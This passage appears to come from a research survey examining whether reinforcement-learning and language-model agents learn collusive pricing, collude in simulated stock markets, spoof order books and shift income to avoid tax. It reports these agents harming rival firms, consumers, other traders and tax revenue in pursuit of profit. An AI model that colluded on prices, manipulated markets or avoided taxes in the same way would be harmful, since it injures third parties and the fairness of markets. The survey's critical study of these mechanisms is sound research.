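As controls, Calvano and colleagues used sellers that could not punish price cuts, or that punishment would do little to deter. Sellers without memory earned only slightly more than rounding would explain, although memoryless learners of other designs do reach high prices. Rounding raises profits because the competitive price is not among the prices sellers can choose. If both sellers choose the next price up, 1.51, the profit gain is already about 12%.

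Reducing foresight had a similar effect. As the discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit gain dropped from 85% to 16%. Because the sellers learned from scratch at each value, this is evidence that they charge high prices because of the effect on later profits. The evidence is weakened somewhat because the discount factor also changes how quickly new results displace old ones in the table. Calvano and colleagues attribute a small rise in the profit gain, which occurred when they reduced foresight even further, to this second effect.

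So high prices in this market depend on the sellers' memory and foresight, and the rules alone do not produce them. This does not explain how the sellers use their memory.

### A forced price cut, round by round

Calvano and colleagues tested pairs of sellers that had finished learning by forcing one seller to cut its price for a single round. The most common shared price was 1.78. When one seller cut from 1.78 to 1.58, the other charged about 1.54 in the next round, and the first seller went down slightly further, to about 1.55. In most cases, prices returned to their original level after five to seven rounds.

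The table below shows whether the price cut is profitable. The prices in rounds 3 to 7 are illustrative, chosen to match the reported length of the recovery, and the profits are calculated from the demand formula.

| Round | Price of the seller that cut | Rival's price | Profit of the seller that cut | Change from 0.323 | Discounted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | | |
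| 1 | 1.58 | 1.78 | 0.355 | +0.032 | +0.032 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 1.54 | 0.249 | −0.074 | −0.070 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.265 | −0.058 | −0.052 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 0.279 | −0.044 | −0.037 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0.292 | −0.031 | −0.025 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 0.304 | −0.019 | −0.015 |
| 7 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.314 | −0.009 | −0.006 |
| 8 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.323 | 0 | 0 |

The seller gains 0.032 at once and loses 0.205 later, a net loss of about 0.17. Staying at 1.78 forever would earn it a discounted profit of 0.323/(1 − 0.95) = 6.46, so the cut loses it nearly 3% of that. Calvano and colleagues report an average loss of 3–4%, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. In their replication, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found an average gain of 0.035 and a later loss of 0.208, and the cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. With the prices in the table, the cut would be profitable only for a seller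 that valued the next round's profit at less than about a third of this round's.

### Price wars after price rises

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed price wars after price rises, a result Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later reproduced. Epivent and Lambin add that algorithms may settle on outcomes worse than competition and punish departures from those too. They accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, though a human cartel would have little reason to punish a price rise.

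A pricing rule that reacts to price rises can still deter price cuts. Den Boer and colleagues analyse a version of the market with only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. The "win-stay, lose-shift" rule can sustain the monopoly price there. A seller that follows it charges the monopoly price if both sellers charged the same price in the last round, and the competitive price otherwise. If one of two such sellers cuts its price once, their prices differ, so both charge the competitive price in the next round. Their prices then match, so both return to the monopoly price. The seller that made the cut earns 0.03 more in the first round but 0.115 less in the second. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) uses a simple market to make strategies easier to interpret, and its most successful Q-learners learn this rule.

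Calvano and colleagues argue that the response is a punishment. After a small cut, from 1.78 to 1.74, both sellers drop to about 1.55 in the next round. They argue that a system drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away from it. This argument is weaker because the sellers' tables are not smooth. Neighbouring entries are separate estimates, so a seller can jump from a high price to a low one without the jump having any purpose.

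The return to high prices does not necessarily mean that the sellers have resumed cooperation after a punishment. Once learning stops, each of the 225 situations leads to only one next situation, so prices must eventually repeat. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that in 914 of 1,024 trained pairs, every situation led to the same resting point or cycle, so prices in those pairs return after any disturbance. Even pairs with random tables returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, after 14 rounds on average. Training made the return faster and more reliable, with trained pairs returning in 99% of trials, after 5 rounds on average.

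### What the sellers never tried

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin attribute seemingly collusive prices to poor exploration. According to the summary in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024), sellers lock in high prices early because they have not explored enough alternatives.

Some of Calvano and colleagues' results count against this explanation. They varied exploration so that random choices reached each entry between 4 and about 450 times, and the profit gain never fell below 70%. It tended to be highest when exploration was extensive and the learning rate was low. With more exploration, each seller's policy was also more likely to be a best response to the other's. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues maintain in *Algorithmic Collusion*, a later reply to a related criticism, that sellers exploring at random learn genuine collusion.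 In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), sellers choose how much to explore. They explore so much that collusion becomes harder, but it still occurs.

One of the original robustness checks fits the lock-in explanation much better. When every entry began at the same high value and random exploration was off, the sellers earned almost the full monopoly profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that Calvano and colleagues later classified such high prices as spurious.

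The timing of the visits may also matter more than their number. Under the main experiment's schedule, half of the 20 random visits to an entry happen in about the first 58,000 rounds, when each seller still picks at random at least 79% of the time. At that stage, a seller mostly learns how to respond to a random rival, and den Boer and colleagues calculate that the best price against such a rival is 1.58. The starting estimates favour the same price. In Calvano and colleagues' results, sellers respond to a cut with a price of roughly 1.5 to 1.6, whether they had been charging 1.62 or 1.97. Some of the apparent punishment may therefore be left over from early training. This would also make punishments look harsher in sessions with higher prices, since prices would drop further to reach the same level. Calvano and colleagues had taken the link between harsh punishment and high profit as a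 sign of genuine collusion.

### Price cuts that would have paid

After a one-round price cut, the seller follows its table again, charging about 1.55 and so taking part in the price war. A seller that knew its rival's whole table could instead plan several prices ahead, for example by choosing its second and third prices to bring the rival back to a high price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best plan against each frozen rival and found that it would raise discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only one of the 1,024 pairs consisted of two sellers that could not increase their profit by changing their plans.

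This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that both sellers were playing a best response in about half the sessions, and that sellers lost only 0.2% on average by not doing so. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the original calculation considered one changed price at a time, at the prices the sellers normally charge, and so missed plans that continue into unfamiliar situations. They also used a different stopping rule, ending training after two million rounds whether or not the sellers had settled. When they trained five pairs under the original rule, the average improvement was still 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to give a precise figure.

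They also matched trained sellers with a hand-written rival that charges a high price until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Within four rounds, 77% of the trained sellers had undercut it. This is a harsh test, because the sellers' tables were frozen and they could not learn how a new rival behaves. A seller may be able to punish price cuts and still not recognise that an unfamiliar rival will punish its own.

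Trained sellers generally cooperate poorly with sellers they did not train with. When Calvano and colleagues put sellers from different sessions together, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. After they switched learning on, the gain returned to most of its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept learning off and measured prices instead of profits. They found that the average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

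Some researchers still regard the original account as settled. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) treats the learned policies as an implicit penal code, with a punishment for each seller that deviates, but it cites Calvano and colleagues' experiments as evidence. Those experiments show that the usual response to a simple price cut makes the cut unprofitable, but not that this response keeps prices up, because there were better ways to undercut that the sellers had never tried. Whether the sellers' behaviour changes in the way a punishment strategy would is still an open question.

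### Training time and identical software

Den Boer and colleagues use the two-price market to explain why learning takes so long. While both sellers choose mostly at random, punishment is pointless because a random rival does not respond to it. Two sellers following win-stay, lose-shift can be in equilibrium only once the share of random choices falls below 29%. This takes about 12,300 rounds on den Boer and colleagues' schedule, which reduces random choices faster than the original.

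At that point most sellers are still charging the low price. Both sellers usually have to try the high price by chance in the same round to learn that it is worth keeping. The probability of this falls from 2.1% at first to 0.008% by round 40,000. Once may not be enough, because a seller that tries the high price alone earns little and lowers its estimate of that price's value again.

In the end, 41% of pairs adopted win-stay, lose-shift, 2% adopted a rule that punishes a price cut forever, and 4% always competed. The remaining 53% or so settled on pairs of rules that were not an equilibrium. When den Boer and colleagues reduced exploration ten times as fast, the share of pairs with either punishing rule fell from 46% to 16%, and at a hundred times the speed it was 1%.

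Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is a problem. They point out that profits start to rise long before the sellers settle, and that firms could train their software in a simulation first. But sellers trained separately lose most of their coordination when they first meet, so training in advance removes only some of the delay. Calvano and colleagues also suggest that algorithms that update many similar entries at once would learn faster.

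Another concern is whether the high prices depend on the sellers being alike. The final version of *Artificial Collusion* notes that the sellers all use Q-learning, although the first alternative pricing rule that den Boer and colleagues tried outperforms it. The sellers also start at the same moment and have the same settings and price lists. Den Boer and colleagues think that so much synchronisation would itself suggest a cartel agreement. *Beyond Human Intervention* supports part of this criticism, finding that high profits for all sellers become difficult to reach when their learning settings differ. A modified algorithm that has two objectives and learns to model the other sellers restores those profits. High prices among dissimilar sellers are therefore possible, but in these experiments they required a more deliberate design.

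The number of available prices also matters, but it is unclear how much. With 100 prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit gain of 70%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that average prices were 24% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This figure measures price rather than profit, but by the demand formula, a price at that level gives a profit gain of about 37%. Their shorter training probably explains some of the remaining difference, since a larger table needs more exploration.

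### Markets with a last round

Sellers can punish a rival for cutting its price only if there is still time before sales end. Friedrich and colleagues studied a market modelled on airline tickets, in which each seller has a fixed number of seats to sell before departure. Each seller sees the latest prices and the remaining seats, and learns with a neural network instead of a table. After departure, the market starts again with a new flight.

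In theory, collusion should be impossible in such a market. Nobody can punish a price cut in the last round, so both sellers should cut their prices then. Because they will do this whatever happened earlier, the threat of low prices in the last round can't deter a cut in the second-to-last. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In practice, learners may not reason this far back, but the threat should still weaken as departure approaches. A seller that keeps its price high only to avoid punishment should then cut it, whereas one that is stuck at a high price has no reason to.

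Friedrich and colleagues trained sellers with two common deep-learning methods, Proximal Policy Optimization and Deep Q-Networks, and both learned to collude. They report that the sellers kept prices high through a reward-and-punishment scheme. The sellers had also learned the competitive best response, so it is less likely that prices stayed high because they had never discovered undercutting. Prices stayed high when the learning settings changed, except when the researchers deliberately made the learning targets unstable, in which case sellers converged to competitive behaviour. These results extend the finding beyond tabular learning and infinitely repeated games, though the sellers still trained for many flights against the same opponents.

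### Firms that choose their software

In most of these experiments the researchers decide which algorithm each firm uses, but in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let the firms choose. They first trained a large set of pricing policies and sorted them by how well each did with its training partner and against an opponent that exploited it as effectively as possible. Each firm then picked a type of policy and a rule for updating it, and the two firms played for a limited number of rounds. Luo and colleagues looked for pairs of choices that neither firm would want to change.

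When the firms had equal costs, at least one such pair of choices led to collusion for each kind of algorithm they tested, including Q-learning. High prices can therefore persist even when firms choose their software out of self-interest. Collusion between Q-learners was weaker when they had fewer rounds to play or began with pessimistic estimates of future profit, and unequal costs reduced it substantially. In Calvano and colleagues' market, where firms could not respond to a cost difference by changing their software, the profit gain was still 71% when one firm's unit cost was a quarter of the other's.

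Luo and colleagues also found that some Q-learning policies do well even against a rival that responds as profitably as it can, and draw that rival into colluding. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated large average gains from deviating, so their figures may overstate how exposed a firm would be if it selected its policy carefully. Luo and colleagues found no credible threats, meaning punishments that would be in the punisher's own interest to carry out, but they suggest that realistic collusion may not need them. This is consistent with the original experiment, in which the sellers very rarely had a best response for every situation.

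### What the designers supplied

Den Boer and colleagues describe the existence of collusive equilibria as in a sense pre-programmed, because it results from the designers' choices. The designers let the sellers remember each other's prices, gave them prices above the competitive level to choose from, and made them explore less over time. These choices made punishment possible but did not require it. In the two-price market, a seller can follow any of 16 rules, including always charging the low price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also wrote two punishing rules by hand that could be stored in the same kind of table as the trained sellers' rules, but the entries in the trained sellers' tables looked nothing like them.

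The learned behaviour is new relative to the written rules, because the code contains no instruction for responding to a price cut. Further evidence is that sellers that had not trained together failed to keep prices high when first paired, although they ran identical code and differed only in the random events of their training. If the code had specified how to keep prices high, they should have managed it from the first round.

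## Simulated stock traders that earn collusive profits

The Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study remember their rival's exact price, so they can respond to any price cut. Stock traders have less information, because they see the market price but not whose orders moved it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learners in a simulated stock market and found that they earned more than they would have by competing. When prices contained little random noise, the learners traded cautiously and punished aggressive trading. When prices were noisy, they traded cautiously because they had wrongly learned that aggressive trading was unprofitable.

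### How an order moves the price

The simulation extends a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Each round has a new asset, which expires when the round ends. It is worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. There are four kinds of participant:

- Informed traders know what the asset is worth this round. There are two of them in the main experiments, and both are Q-learners.
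- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.
- Information-insensitive investors ignore news about the asset. They buy when the price is below 1 and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the total of the informed and noise orders, but not who placed them. It sets a price that keeps its own holdings small and is close to the asset's true value.

In the main setting, information-insensitive investors sell 500 units for every 1 that the price rises. The pricing rule then comes to almost exactly

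price = 1 + 0.002 × (informed orders + noise orders)

An informed trader earns the asset's value minus the price on each unit it buys. Suppose the asset is worth 2.2 this round and the noise traders' orders cancel out:

| Trader A buys | Trader B buys | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1.80 | 80 | 80 |
| 150 | 150 | 1.60 | 90 | 90 |
| 200 | 150 | 1.70 | 100 | 75 |

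The first row is the competitive outcome, because neither trader can gain by changing its own order. The second row is what a cartel would choose. The cartel earns only 12.5% more than competing traders, compared with 51% more in Calvano and colleagues' market.

Each learner chooses among 15 order sizes, based on the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. There are 3,100 possible situations, and a table entry for each order size in each situation makes 46,500 entries. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and ended a session when no trader's policy had changed for a million rounds. Sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

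With little noise, the learners gained about 75% of the difference between competitive and cartel profit, which put their profits about 10% above the competitive level. These high profits are weak evidence of a strategy because the traders could choose only from a narrow range of order sizes. In the example, the available orders would run from 145 to 205, just beyond the cartel and competitive orders. By the profit formula, two traders that picked from these orders at random would gain about 68% of the difference.

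### Punishing aggressive trades

Economists have long known how a cartel might work when its members can't observe one another. Each member trades cautiously until the price crosses a threshold, and then they all trade competitively for a while as punishment. In the example, a trader that buys 200 instead of 150 gains 10 at once. If both traders then buy 200 in a similar next round, that trader loses 10, which is worth 9.5 today at the discount factor of 0.95. One round of punishment is therefore slightly too little to deter it, but two rounds are enough because the losses are worth about 18.5.

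This works only if the price reliably shows what the other trader did. The aggressive order moves the price from 1.60 to 1.70. In the low-noise market, noise orders have a standard deviation of 0.1 and typically move the price by 0.0002, so the extra buying is easy to detect. In the high-noise market, the standard deviation is 100 and noise typically moves the price by 0.2, twice the effect of the aggressive order.

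Dou and colleagues prove that such a cartel is impossible if there is too much noise or too little trading by information-insensitive investors. When those investors are scarce, the market maker concentrates on accurate pricing, so informed traders must trade cautiously to avoid giving away what they know, and the price carries little information about their orders. In the simulations with few such investors, each unit traded also moves the price about 100 times as far, so the informed traders place orders about 100 times smaller, and the same amount of noise hides them much better.

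To test whether the learners punish deviations, Dou and colleagues added a surprise order to the noise traders' flow, so that the price moved as if someone had traded aggressively. A surprise of 0.25% of a trader's usual order had no effect on average. After surprises of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, both learners traded more aggressively in the next round, by similar amounts each time, and slightly more aggressively in the round after that. The learners therefore seem to react only when the surprise exceeds a threshold. They also punish when nobody has deviated, as the theory predicts for traders that see only the price.

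In the most convincing test, the learners were trained again without access to the previous price. They could no longer keep trading cautiously, and their profits fell to the competitive level. The market's rules and the list of order sizes stayed the same, so neither can explain the earlier profits.

Early in training, when rivals trade at random, large orders earn the most, so both learners favour them. Large orders do badly once both traders use them, and their estimated value falls. Eventually, small orders have the higher estimate when the last price moved only moderately. Both learners then place small orders, which keep the next price movement moderate, so they continue to place small orders. After a large price movement, large orders still have the highest estimate, so the learners place them. This looks like punishment, but the learners haven't worked out that punishment deters.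 Dou and colleagues call the process pattern recognition rather than logical reasoning.

Some of Dou and colleagues' evidence is weaker than it looks. They compare the learners' responses with those of a theoretical cartel, but they chose the cartel's threshold and the length and probability of its punishments to match the simulations. All the surprises pushed the price in the direction that aggressive trading would, so they cannot show whether the learners would respond in the same way to unusually cautious trading, as many Q-learning sellers do to price rises. Dou and colleagues also report that no small change of plan would benefit a trader, but in the pricing market Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found large gains from plans that differed over several rounds.

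### Writing off a good order after bad luck

With a lot of noise, the learners still earned high profits, but for a different reason. Suppose a trader judges two order sizes by the average profit it has made with each, and always picks the one with the higher average. Its rival buys 150 in every round and the asset is always worth 2.2. On average, buying 200 would earn 100 a round and buying 150 would earn 90. The trader tries 200 first, in a round when noise traders happen to be buying heavily.

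| Round | Trader buys | Noise traders | Price | Profit | Average for 200 | Average for 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | Buy 200 | 2.10 | 20 | 20 | none yet |
| 2 | 150 | Do nothing | 1.60 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| 3 | 150 | Buy 100 | 1.80 | 60 | 20 | 75 |
| 4 | 150 | Sell 100 | 1.40 | 120 | 20 | 90 |
| 5 | 150 | Buy 200 | 2.00 | 30 | 20 | 75 |

The noise traders buy as heavily in round 5 as in round 1, but by then the smaller order's average includes three earlier results, so it stays well above 20. The average then settles near 90, so the trader never buys 200 again and never corrects its mistake.

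Good luck has only a temporary effect. If the noise traders had sold 200 in round 1, the trader would have earned 180 and bought 200 again. Ordinary results would then have brought the average down towards 100, its correct value. Only underestimates last, and they are more common for large orders because the same price movement affects more units. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning bias. If both traders make the mistake, each earns 90 instead of the competitive 80.

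The simulated learners try each order size at random more than a million times, so one bad result can't have this much effect. But at their learning rate of 0.01, the latest 100 results for an entry carry 63% of the weight. A run of bad luck late in training, when random tries are rare, can therefore outweigh all the earlier results.

Like the linked errors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, this bias leaves outdated estimates uncorrected, but here the errors come from random noise. Traders that act at random also make mistakes, but independently of one another. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that a market that works well with such traders may work badly when learning agents make the same errors. Over-pruning is one such error, since it makes every learner too cautious.

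Several tests distinguish the two explanations:

| Change | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Force one trader to trade aggressively for a round | Both trade aggressively in the next round, and both lose money | The other trader does not respond |
| Increase the noise | Profits fall | Profits rise |
| Make the traders value the future less | Profits fall | Little change |

Punishment is the main mechanism when the standard deviation of the noise orders is below about 3, and over-pruning is the main one when it is above about 20. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) describes the results as collusive in both of these ranges but not between them.

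Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion, the first through "artificial intelligence" and the second through "artificial stupidity". They accept that the second may not count under Calvano and colleagues' definition. That seems right, since only its own mistaken estimate deters a trader in the noisy market from trading aggressively. Both outcomes affect everyone else similarly, making prices less accurate and making it harder to trade without moving them. Each learner earned about 54 a round in both markets. With little noise, nearly all of the learners' profit came from the information-insensitive investors. With more noise, those investors lost 88 a round and the noise traders lost 20.

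### Replications and language-model traders

Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the exercise with Q-learners in a version of Kyle's market in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* The learners' orders ended up 86% of the way from the competitive size to the cartel size. When one trader was forced to deviate, its rival did not react, and the deviation earned an extra 23% of a round's competitive profit. Learners that ignored the future, and so could not be deterred by punishment, traded even more cautiously. The caution disappeared when learners also updated their estimates for orders they had not placed. These results support the over-pruning explanation. The evidence for punishment is weaker. In a low-noise market the rival did respond to a deviation, but not strongly enough to make it unprofitable.

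Tran and Yu also used language models as traders. In the prompt, they described the market, told the model to maximise its total profit and showed it the last 30 rounds, without mentioning competition, collusion or punishment. To test whether the models followed fixed rules, they varied the amount of noise trading. If noise trading doubles, a trader following either the competitive or the cartel strategy should double its orders.

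A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, failed this test after reinforcement learning against copies of itself. It had learned to order exactly the asset value given in its prompt. In one market, the competitive order was 1.41 times the value and the cartel order was 1.06 times, so the model looked like a cartel member and earned 1.15 times the competitive profit. With half as much noise trading, the competitive order would be 0.71 times the value, and the same rule would look extremely aggressive. The model's rival did not respond to forced deviations, and the model followed the same rule when it traded alone.

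Without this training, GPT-5.5 traded close to the competitive level regardless of how much noise trading there was. Qwen3-8B traded far too aggressively when there was little noise trading and more cautiously than a cartel when there was a lot. The rival did not respond measurably to a deviation in either case. The test can detect punishment, because models did respond when Tran and Yu told them to punish.

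Other experiments use the double auction. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studies whether language-model sellers collude more when they can message each other. A survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), reports that sellers in such an auction colluded much more when they could exchange messages, and less under regulatory oversight. The survey also notes that few studies observe agents trading together in a live market.

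*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) questions how to interpret high prices in these auctions, because language-model traders did not reach the efficiency that people reliably reach in the same auction. If the models' prices are above equilibrium even when they are not cooperating, a high price is not clear evidence of collusion. Researchers would first need to know what prices the same models reach when they can't coordinate.

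### Misleading the market

In a follow-up study, Dou, Goldstein and Ji gave their simulated traders a planning module to anticipate how today's trades will affect later prices. Goldstein reports that these traders respond to good news by pushing the price above the asset's true value, then sell gradually as it falls back. They profit at the expense of momentum traders, who buy because the price is rising. According to *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026), the traders coordinate without communicating, and they settle on creating bubbles when momentum trading is strong.

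Spoofing is another way to mislead a market. A spoofer who wants to sell places large buy orders slightly below the current price. Other traders take these as a sign of demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer then sells to them and cancels the buy orders. US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before anyone can accept it.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled a trader moving through a small grid towards a target portfolio. The trader could buy or sell either of two contracts honestly, do the same "manipulatively", or do nothing. The grid contained an obstacle representing a shortage of willing sellers, and a manipulative order shifted it. The program calculated the best action from a full description of the grid, without learning by trial and error.

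Spoofing was among the best actions in most positions. From one position, it reached the target in two steps instead of four. When Martínez-Miranda and colleagues raised the cost of each manipulative action from 1 to 4.53, as a fine might, only honest actions remained optimal. The researchers had put spoofing on the trader's list of actions and specified what it would achieve, so the trader did not invent it. They acknowledge that manipulation might not be optimal in a more complex grid.

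Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, comes closer to showing that an agent can discover spoofing. A Q-learner had six actions, none of them labelled as manipulation:

- buy immediately
- place a bid slightly below the current price
- sell everything
- cancel all open orders
- replace an old bid with a new one
- do nothing

The trading agent's reward was its trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. The simulated market contained 1,000 ordinary traders and ten high-frequency traders that predicted prices from the orders waiting to trade. Byrd also trained a neural network to recognise spoofing, using sequences of 20 orders from a hand-coded spoofer and from honest traders.

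A learner that could only buy, sell or do nothing earned $405 a day and received a score of almost zero from the detector. The learner with all six actions earned $61,764 a day, mainly from the high-frequency traders. Its average score was 0.755, close to the 0.842 of a hand-written spoofing policy. Its code contained no rule for combining bids, sales and cancellations in this way.

Byrd calls the spoofing inadvertent, counts a high detector score as spoofing, and does not claim that the agent intended to mislead anyone. The score shows that the agent's order sequences resemble a spoofer's, and the other traders' losses show that the sequences had an effect. The profit comparison is hard to interpret because the restricted learner could neither cancel orders nor place bids below the current price, so some of the extra profit may come from ordinary use of such bids. When Byrd penalised sequences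 that looked like spoofing, the learner still earned about $20,000 a day with scores below 0.1, so either there was a profitable honest strategy or the detector missed some of the manipulation. Retraining the agent in a market where nobody looks at waiting orders would help show whether it places and cancels bids because of their effect on other traders.

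## Simulated economies where agents avoid taxes and barter

The Q-learning sellers and stock traders each choose one number per round. An agent in a simulated economy can gather wood, offer it for sale, carry it elsewhere or do nothing, so its strategy may take hundreds of steps. Designers also specify far more in such an economy, including what agents can own, how much effort work takes and when taxes fall due, and any of these decisions can make a clever-looking behaviour easy to find.

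### Gatherers and builders

In *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), agents learned to avoid tax by varying their incomes from one tax period to the next. A revised version from 2021 describes an economy in which four or ten agents move around a grid and choose among 50 actions.

| | What the designers fixed | What they left to learning |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Wood and stone regrow in set places | Where to go and what to collect |
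| Building | One wood and one stone make a house, which pays 10 to 30 coins depending on the agent's building skill | Whether to build or to sell the materials |
| Trade | A double auction with prices from 0 to 10 coins | What to bid and ask |
| Effort | Moving or gathering costs 0.21 units of labour, trading 0.05 and building 2.1 | How hard to work |
| Tax | Seven income brackets, a tax year of 100 steps, and an equal share of the revenue for everyone | When to earn |

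Each agent's reward is the change in its utility:

utility = (coins^0.77 − 1)/0.77 − total labour

Because the exponent is below 1, each extra coin is worth slightly less than the one before. Another coin is worth about 0.35 units of labour to an agent with 100 coins, but about 0.20 to an agent with 1,000, which is less than the labour a single move takes.

The agents start with no knowledge of the economy. They share one neural network, which receives each agent's skill, possessions and surroundings as input. Many actions incur a labour penalty but few earn coins, so an agent that explores at random can learn that doing nothing is best. Zheng and colleagues therefore introduced the penalty gradually.

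After training, agents with low building skill gathered and sold materials, while highly skilled agents bought materials and built houses. Suppose wood and stone sell for 5 coins each. The least skilled agent would get 10 coins for building a house, but selling the materials would earn it the same amount for 0.1 units of labour instead of 2.1. The most skilled agent would get 30 coins for a house and keep 20 after paying for the materials. No rule assigns these jobs, but the payments give agents a strong incentive to take them.

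The map also contributes to the division of labour. In the layout that Zheng and colleagues analyse in most detail, the least skilled agent starts beside the wood and the most skilled starts in an empty corner. Agents can walk between corners, but the least skilled agent already starts in a good place to gather. Other layouts varied who started near the materials, though the detailed figures on specialisation come from this one. Swapping the starting corners and retraining would show how much of the division of labour depends on skill.

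### Moving income between tax years

A simulation lasts ten tax years. An agent's taxable income is the increase in its coins since the start of the year. Unsold wood is therefore untaxed, and buying materials lowers the year's taxable income. An agent that stocks up in one year and builds in the next moves income from the first year to the second.

Whether this saves tax depends on the rates. Suppose an agent earns 300 coins over two years, and the tax has two brackets, one for the first 100 coins of a year's income and one for the rest. Leaving aside its share of the revenue, the agent pays:

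| Tax rates | 150 coins each year | 300 coins, then nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on the first 100, 10% above | 55 + 55 = 110 | 70 + 0 = 70 |
| 10% on the first 100, 50% above | 35 + 35 = 70 | 110 + 0 = 110 |

When tax rates fall as income rises, the agent saves 40 coins by earning everything in one year instead of over two, because it goes through the high-rate bracket only once. The same plan costs it 40 coins when rates rise with income.

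Zheng and colleagues found that when tax schedules had lower rates on some higher incomes, high-income agents shifted work between years and paid less tax than they would have on a constant income. One such schedule came from a second neural network, which learned to set tax rates that would improve social welfare. On average, its rates were highest on income between 39 and 160 coins and much lower between 160 and 510. The researchers saw no such tax avoidance under a schedule based on the US federal income tax, where rates only rise with income.

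The comparison with the US schedule is weaker evidence of avoidance than it seems. When rates only rise, an uneven income is never taxed less than the same total spread evenly, so no agent could have shown a saving there. When rates fall, any income that swings between brackets produces a saving, even if the swings come from a temporary shortage of stone. The right baseline is therefore an agent whose income fluctuates for reasons unrelated to tax. Better evidence would be incomes that vary more from year to year under falling rates than with no tax.

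Tax avoidance is still a plausible explanation. The agents can see the tax rates and how much of the year has passed, their reward depends on the coins they keep, and they trained for a billion steps with taxes in force. They cannot evade tax, though, because they have no action for hiding income. Zheng and colleagues ran this layout with ten random seeds, and they warn against applying the results to any real economy.

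### How agents learned to barter

The agents in *The AI Economist* have coins and a built-in auction, while those in *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Johanson, Hughes and colleagues, 2022) exchange goods directly. In their simulated world, Fruit Market, agents differ in what they produce well and what they like to consume. They can move, produce goods, make offers to one another and consume what they have. At first they don't know what their actions do, or that the other agents have their own goals.

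Economics textbooks usually assume that people already know how to trade, so if Alice has corn and wants chickens, and Bob has chickens and wants corn, they swap. A learning agent has to make a trade by accident before it can learn that trading is beneficial. Johanson and colleagues compare this to teaching a pigeon to bowl by waiting for it to do something like bowling and then rewarding it. They argue that reinforcement learning is good at strengthening weak behaviours but poor at producing ones that never occur by chance.

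Agents are much more likely to trade by accident when a trade takes fewer actions. For a rough estimate, suppose each agent has 20 actions and chooses at random 10% of the time. It then takes any particular action it would not otherwise choose with probability 0.1/20, or 1 in 200. If a trade needs only one matching offer from each of two agents, they trade by accident about once in 40,000 attempts, which is frequent in a long training run. If a trade needs six particular actions, such as walking over, dropping the goods and picking up the payment, the chance is about 1 in 64 trillion.

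Johanson and colleagues tested such choices and found that they could help trade emerge or hinder it. They tried letting agents drop goods, give them away, or accept a particular offer. They also compared a rule that required two offers to mirror each other with one that only required them to be compatible. Other tests changed the penalties for hunger and movement, the agents' neural network, and whether agents could consume the goods they traded.

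Learning and different tastes are therefore not enough to produce barter. The designers' offer system makes trades easier to discover. It also removes the risk that an agent drops its goods first and gets nothing in return, because the goods in matched offers change hands at the same time. The agents still had to learn which goods to produce, what to offer and how much to ask for.

### From local prices to merchants

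Production, consumption and prices mostly moved as economics predicts when Johanson and colleagues changed supply or demand. Prices also differed between places, depending on which goods were plentiful nearby. This is only weak evidence of strategy, since Gode and Sunder's random traders also produced sensible market outcomes. But those traders had a rule against taking losses, while the agents in Fruit Market had to learn what a good was worth to them.

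Once price differences had appeared between regions, some agents became merchants, buying goods where they were cheap and selling them where they were expensive. Suppose one banana buys two apples in the west, where apples are plentiful, and one apple buys two bananas in the east, where bananas are plentiful. An agent with one banana can buy two apples in the west and sell them in the east for four bananas. An agent that wandered and traded at random would carry apples west as often as east, so it would make no steady profit from the difference.

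The designers chose where goods were plentiful and the penalty for moving, which made price differences likely. The prices themselves came from what the other agents had learned, so the opportunity to become a merchant did not exist when training began. Johanson and colleagues argue that other learners can keep creating opportunities in this way, and that agents discover new behaviour by pursuing profit rather than by acting at random. The merchant's routine was also easier to discover because each part was useful by itself. A further test would be to swap the regions where each good is plentiful and retrain the agents. The merchants should then carry goods in the opposite direction.

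### Learning firms among rule-following firms

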